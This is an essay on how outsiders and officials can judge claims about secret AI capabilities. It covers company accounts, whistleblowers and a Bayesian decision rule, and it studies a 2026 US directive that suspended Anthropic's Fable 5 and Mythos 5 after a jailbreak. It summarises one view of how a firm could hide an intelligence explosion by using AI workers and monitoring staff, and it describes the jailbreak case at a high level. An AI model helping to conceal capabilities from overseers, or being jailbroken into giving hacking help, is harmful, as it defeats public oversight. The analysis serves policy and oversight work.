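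A company's accounts can show whether it is using more computing than its products require. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Third-quarter spending was only slightly above the quarterly average for the first half, while revenue was about twice its first-half average. These totals give no sign of a large hidden project, but they don't separate work for customers from research.

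The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's future commitments at about $895 billion, which is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Nearly all of that is for computing. A company might sign such contracts because it had seen something extraordinary in its laboratory, or because it expected its coding tools to keep selling and feared that rivals would buy the chips first.

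Revenue is even weaker evidence about a system that nobody can buy. Anthropic's figures imply that its revenue grew by about 140% from the first quarter to the second and then by 47% in the third. Competition, prices or a shortage of computing could have slowed that growth, so the slowdown doesn't show that its best internal model was improving more slowly. A secret system might make money in other ways, such as trading shares, but unusual trading profits can also come from luck or good human traders.

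The pace of releases is ambiguous too. A company that stops releasing models might be hiding a major advance, having technical trouble or taking more care. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the new one. But it notes that Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and argues that, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, something really was delayed.

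Discoveries are better evidence, because outsiders can check some of them. In July Alpöge posted a Claude-generated counterexample to the well-known Jacobian conjecture. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof, but Alpöge's proof followed three months later. A series of discoveries like this suggests rapid progress inside a company, though more staff time or a bigger computing budget could also produce it. The company also decides which discoveries to announce and when.

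A sudden stop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He could infer this because physicists normally published everything. Leading AI companies have kept many of their methods secret for years for commercial reasons, so outsiders could infer much less from their silence.

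Changes in hiring are also ambiguous evidence of what a company's AI can do. A company whose AI could do research might stop recruiting junior engineers, but so might a company that was short of money or wanted a smaller team. A hiring freeze would be stronger evidence if the company increased its output during the freeze without shifting work to contractors.

### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

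An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities grow extremely fast. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, argues that a company might be able to hide one and gives several motives for doing so. The company would benefit more from using its best system for research than from selling it, and might fear theft, a government takeover or an order to stop. Publicity could also make rivals race harder.

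Secrets usually get out because many people know them. According to the essay, AI workers could replace most of those people. A small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company can erase these workers' memories and record all their messages. Managers could move the other staff to unrelated projects to avoid mass dismissals that would attract attention. They could also use AI to monitor employees' computers and to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

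The essay accepts that foreign spies might find out, that training might require contact with customers, and that data centres are hard to hide. But most of the construction would happen before the explosion began, and a data centre full of AI researchers looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Outsiders might notice that a company had more computing power than its public models needed, but only if they knew how much those models needed. A company with a secret lead could also sell small, efficient models and keep most of its chips for internal use.

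Money looked like a serious obstacle when the essay appeared. The essay estimated a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion, with great uncertainty, and asked whether investors would pay that for something they couldn't see. By 30 September 2026, before its listing, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, though it had to pay $69.8 billion under its computing contracts within a year. It raised its funds while selling less capable models to the public, much as the essay had suggested a company could. However, a listed company has to publish accounts every quarter, and METR's staff now have desks at Anthropic.

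The essay calls a secret explosion "somewhat unlikely" but plausible, which seems about right. One reader objected that it assumed a sudden jump in ability, and its author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden outside. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. Each release would handle tasks about three times as long as the last. If the doubling time shrank to one month, the next release on the same schedule would handle tasks 64 times as long. Outsiders would see these unusually large steps only if the company kept releasing its best models.

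Even under ordinary secrecy, the public learns about new AI capabilities late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, companies' internal models would handle tasks about 1.8 to 5.7 times as long as the public expects.

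Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the public should know what the latest systems can do. Under secrecy, he expects a few dozen people to judge whether a system is trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials to decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If they did make the system obedient, they would hold enormous power. He also doubts that secrecy would stop rivals from finding out, since Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb while the Manhattan Project was hiding it from Congress.

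He used to think that openness would make the race worse, but changed his mind because he now believes rivals would race as hard as they could anyway. Once companies' systems pass agreed scores, he wants the companies to publish their best internal results on every important measure and their reasons for believing the systems are safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. He doesn't want them to publish their models' weights.

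His argument is persuasive about results and safety arguments, which reveal little about how to build a system. It is less persuasive about access, because 10,000 people are a lot to trust with a model that can break into computers. News that a capability exists can also help rivals who had thought it impossible. The published scores would still come from the company, so somebody would have to audit them. But companies would find it much harder to hide a leap in capability if they had promised to report it, because they would have to lie rather than say nothing.

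### What employees can tell the public

Employees can know about a secret system long before any outside sign appears. American law protects some who report wrongdoing, mostly those who report it to particular officials. An employee who tells the SEC that a company is deceiving investors is protected from retaliation, and can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. The GenesisAI settlement would have been far too small to qualify. Since Anthropic's listing, a law for public companies has also protected its employees when they report suspected fraud to a supervisor.

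California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers who report dangers as well as fraud. It covers employees who work on a frontier developer's most serious risks if they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. In September Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state AI laws. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company official said the bill would still let states make their own whistleblower rules.

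None of these laws gives an employee a general right to tell the public that a secret system is superintelligent. Having such a system isn't illegal, and its abilities may be a trade secret. The employee would need reason to suspect fraud, a danger or some other breach of the law. If the system is classified, staff can complain to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but could go to prison for giving the same details to a newspaper.

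The most widely read warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, who announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with human lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. *Follow the Power*, a commentary by Amuse on X that is hostile to the campaign around him, says his thread had more than 123 million views within a day. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, endorsed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%.

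These statements are good evidence that some well-informed employees are seriously worried. Hubinger's is especially hard to dismiss as the complaint of a former employee. But Coxon produced no internal document or test result, and when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He was predicting what competition might do to the company and did not claim that it had hidden a system. If he had known of one, he would have had a strong reason to hint at it, so his silence is mild evidence that he didn't. But a confidentiality agreement might have kept him quiet, and even if he didn't know of one, he might have worked on a team that wouldn't have been told.

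Much of the criticism of Coxon concerned the advocacy groups that spread his thread within minutes. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has backed some of them. The groups' involvement may explain why so many people read the thread, but it doesn't affect whether Coxon was right.

An employee who knew of a secret leap in AI capability might struggle to convince anyone. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they would probably ignore another one. Readers of the essay suggested bringing logs, internal papers or a lot of correspondence as evidence. One worried that a company could spread false leaks in advance so that nobody would believe a real one.

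Forged documents are now easy to make, so an answer that people can check for themselves would be more convincing than a document. RSA Laboratories published a 617-digit number as a challenge, and nobody has publicly found its two prime factors. If an employee posted them, anyone could check them immediately, though the employee would still need records to show that an AI system had found them.

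## Deciding what to do before the claim is settled

Officials often have to act on a claim about a secret system before anyone can confirm or refute it. A minister who hears that an unreleased model can hack into power stations can't wait years for the evidence to become public. But if the claim is false, an expensive precaution may achieve nothing. The minister therefore needs a way to estimate from partial evidence how likely the claim is to be true, and to decide which precautions are worth taking at that probability.

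### Combining partial evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the minister gives the claim a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. An official then leaves a classified briefing convinced, and the minister judges that such a report is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 8 to 19, so the probability is 8/27, or about 30%. A colleague who started at 1% would reach only about 7%, and one who started at 20% would reach 67%. People can agree about the strength of a report and still disagree about the claim, so it helps if they say what probability they started with.

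A second official who attended the same briefing then says the same thing. The minister would be wrong to multiply by eight again, which would raise the odds to 64 to 19 and the probability to about 77%, because both officials are relying on one presentation, like the companies briefed on the encryption findings. If the second official had also read the raw test logs, her opinion might justify doubling the earlier odds of 8 to 19, which would give a probability of about 46%.

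Evidence against the claim works the same way. Suppose an inspector finds failed tests that the briefing left out, and this finding is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. It would lower the probability from 30%, where it stood after the first official's report, to 12%.

Evidence chosen by the claimant counts for less because a claimant can often find a few good results even when the claim is false. Suppose a demonstration succeeds 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A success in a single demonstration arranged in advance then has a likelihood ratio of eight. But if the claimant can try ten times in private and show only a success, they will almost certainly have one to show if the claim is true, and a 65% chance of having one if it is false. The ratio falls to about 1.5, which raises a 5% probability only to about 7.5%.

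The ratio also depends on the claim. A successful break-in supports a claim about hacking far more strongly than a claim of superintelligence.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking when the loss it can be expected to avert is greater than its cost:

p × L × e > C

A precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* × *e* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *L* is the loss if it is true and nobody acts, *e* is the share of that loss the precaution would avert, and *C* is what the precaution costs. If *L* = 1,000, *e* = 0.4 and *C* = 20, the precaution is worth taking when *p* is above 20/(1,000 × 0.4), or 5%.

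The minister may also have to choose between precautions. Suppose the precaution above restricts who can use the model, while a complete pause would avert 90% of the loss at a cost of 200. At a probability of 30%, the restriction is worth 120 − 20 = 100 and the pause 270 − 200 = 70, so the minister should choose the restriction. If the minister counted one briefing twice and arrived at 77%, the restriction would appear to be worth 288 and the pause 493, and the minister would wrongly order the pause. With these numbers, a pause is better only above 36%.

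Waiting for better evidence can do little harm or be disastrous, depending on whether the loss is about to become irreversible. At a 30% probability, the restriction averts an expected loss of 120. If the loss is equally likely to begin in any week of the next year, waiting two weeks for another test gives up only about 5 of that 120. But if the developer plans to publish the model's weights tomorrow, waiting gives up nearly all of it, because nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied. Precautions can cause irreversible losses too. If a government withdraws a model that hospitals use to find flaws in their networks, an attacker may find a flaw before the hospitals do.

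The rule produces many false alarms. If officials judge probabilities accurately, 19 of every 20 restrictions ordered at exactly 5% will prove unnecessary. The 20 restrictions together cost 400, the same amount that the one useful restriction saves. But repeated false alarms also do harm that is easy to leave out of *C*. People start to ignore warnings, and companies that lose a product over a weak report may stop sharing their findings.

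A claimant who understands the rule can exploit it by exaggerating the loss. If officials accept a figure of 100,000 for *L* instead of 1,000, the threshold for the restriction falls from 5% to 0.05%. A company could then get a rival's model restricted on little more than a rumour, or a state could win concessions by hinting at a secret weapon. Officials should demand separate evidence for the size of the loss. They should also lower the likelihood ratio when the claimant gains from being believed, because false claims are then more common. Claimants have less reason to exaggerate if the precaution burdens them too, for example if a developer that says its model can rob banks has to restrict that model. But this gives developers a reason to keep quiet, so it works only if hiding a dangerous ability would hurt them more than the restriction.

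### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government faced a decision of this kind in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Officials came to believe that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and access hacking abilities that Anthropic had meant to keep from the public.

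The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, which he did that day. Several officials then had the same evidence. The White House also asked the NSA to examine the finding, and the NSA concluded that someone could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. That would count as separate evidence if the NSA ran its own tests, but it is unclear whether it did.

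On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter did give a general reason, that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

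*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He compared the jailbreak to a working "cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find.

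More than 100 security experts objected to this directive, writing that the Mythos models weren't uniquely good at hacking. They wanted defenders to get the models back, and nearly 150 had soon signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent the commerce secretary 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked who had done the technical tests, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to withdraw the order.

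Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to report security risks and coordinate future releases with the government. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

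The most useful evidence came from Anthropic's tests of other models on the same tasks, which found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, Amazon's researchers would have got much the same result whether or not their technique unlocked Mythos's special abilities, so the likelihood ratio was close to one. The directive would also have prevented little harm, because attackers could have used another model.

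The order was highly disruptive. Anthropic said Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A narrower order would have avoided much of this disruption.

Anthropic wanted its product back, so its tests need outside confirmation, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, probably in a day or two. The government may also have had evidence that it hasn't published. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. Given how capable Mythos was, officials could reasonably have restricted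 Fable for a few days while CAISI ran the comparison, but the public evidence doesn't justify keeping the controls for 18 days.

The administration's dispute with Anthropic also made it hard for outsiders to infer much from the order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official gave a technical reason for singling out Anthropic's models, saying no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That would explain why the government treated Mythos differently, but not why it treated Amazon's finding as proof of Mythos-level danger.

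### A graded response

In June, officials went from a phone call to a worldwide licence requirement in about a day. A better procedure would start with steps that impose little burden and are easy to undo, then add stronger ones as the evidence improves. Parts of this procedure exist in law or in published proposals, and the table combines them with suggestions for filling the gaps.

| Step | Who could order it | How to appeal | When secrecy should lapse |
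|---|---|---|---|
| Register the claim | The claimant, voluntarily; Congress could make it compulsory | Ask the registrar to correct the entry | At once for the claim's existence; after a fixed period for its text |
| Preserve the evidence | A court, or a congressional committee by subpoena | Ask a court to narrow the order | When the claim is settled, except for dangerous details |
| Take steps useful either way | Each organisation for its own systems; agencies for the government's | Through an agency's normal process | No secrecy needed |
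| Commission a second cleared team | The European Commission; in the US, an agency with the developer's consent | Object to a team member with a conflict of interest | On completion for the verdict; later for the methods |
| Restrict use | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department, on disputed authority | Urgent hearing before a judge who can see the secret evidence | At once for the order; within 30 days for a summary of the reasons |
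| Pause | The same bodies, preferably under a new US law | The same hearing, with automatic expiry unless the judge renews the order | As for a restriction; full evidence after a fix |

To register a claim, the claimant would file a precise statement of what the system can do and publish a hash of the supporting evidence, as Anthropic already does for software flaws. Registration takes so little effort that it makes sense even for very unlikely claims, and it stops people from exaggerating a claim as they repeat it.

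The evidence may disappear quickly. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Fable customers' data to investigate jailbreaks, so an order to preserve older records could come too late. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had already shut down the model behind most of the agents, and investigators couldn't run it. A preservation order should therefore cover the model and its harness as well as the logs.

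Officials can immediately recommend precautions that are useful even if the claim is false, such as fixing known software flaws, keeping offline backups and moving to post-quantum encryption.

The second team should form its own view before hearing the claimant's presentation and run the same tests on weaker models. In a June essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that governments should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. After the directive, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, technical staff and computing power. That would speed up the work, but a team that relied on Anthropic's staff would be less independent. Existing audit duties won't meet the need for independent testing, since most of them concern safety practices.

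If the second team finds the claim credible, officials can limit the model to vetted users or disable the dangerous function. In June, the government tried a milder restriction when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This was probably much less disruptive than the Fable shutdown, because ordinary customers weren't yet relying on the model.

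Officials also need a way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison was right. Since the companies drafting the scale would be judging their own products, an outside body should check the scores.

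A pause is the hardest step to justify and, in the United States, has the least certain legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat remote access to a model as an export, because Commerce had consistently taken the opposite view of cloud software. In January the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members doubted it already had that power. An Anthropic customer sued over the directive but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never settled the question. In the EU, the AI Act lets the Commission ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine those that don't comply.

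American export-control law also exempts most decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. When a federal court issues an emergency order without notice to the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless a judge extends it. A new law could apply the same terms to a pause, which would force officials to return with better evidence. The June order had no such deadline, and members of Congress had to ask what would end it.

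Secrecy should cover only what would help an attacker or a rival. Commerce sent its order in a private letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Customers had already noticed that the models were gone, so keeping the order secret protected little. There was a stronger case for keeping the jailbreak secret until Anthropic had fixed it. Officials could then follow the convention for software flaws and allow publication about 45 days after the fix, unless they persuaded a judge that a specific danger remained.

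### Who has to prove what

In science, people who make an extraordinary claim normally have to prove it. This rule works for a company that says it has a superintelligent system, because the company holds the evidence. The same rule would require officials to prove that a model is dangerous before they restrict it. Amodei's call for third-party assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions, is a step toward that requirement. But if the danger is real and proving it takes six months, the harm may happen before officials can act.

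Others would require doubters to prove the claim false before anyone carries on as usual. They could compare this with medicine, where a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A developer can also test its model more easily than anyone else. But no finite set of tests can show that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic made a related objection in June, when it said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If doubters had to rule out every possible danger, anyone could stop a product with an accusation that nobody could refute.

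The burden could instead depend on the stakes, as it does in American criminal law. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The decision rule similarly requires stronger evidence for more severe actions. Officials could ask a developer to register a claim on almost no evidence, restrict the model at 5% in the example above, and pause it only above 36%. This seems the best of the three approaches because it allows a quick response to a credible warning without letting every warning stop a product.

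Someone still has to estimate the loss, and an agency that wants more power could choose a high figure. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring agencies to publish their estimates and thresholds before they know which company will be affected. The agency should also have to produce stronger evidence the longer a restriction lasts. In June, much of the burden fell on Anthropic instead. The government initially gave it only verbal evidence, and lifted the controls after the company had built a new filter and promised closer cooperation.
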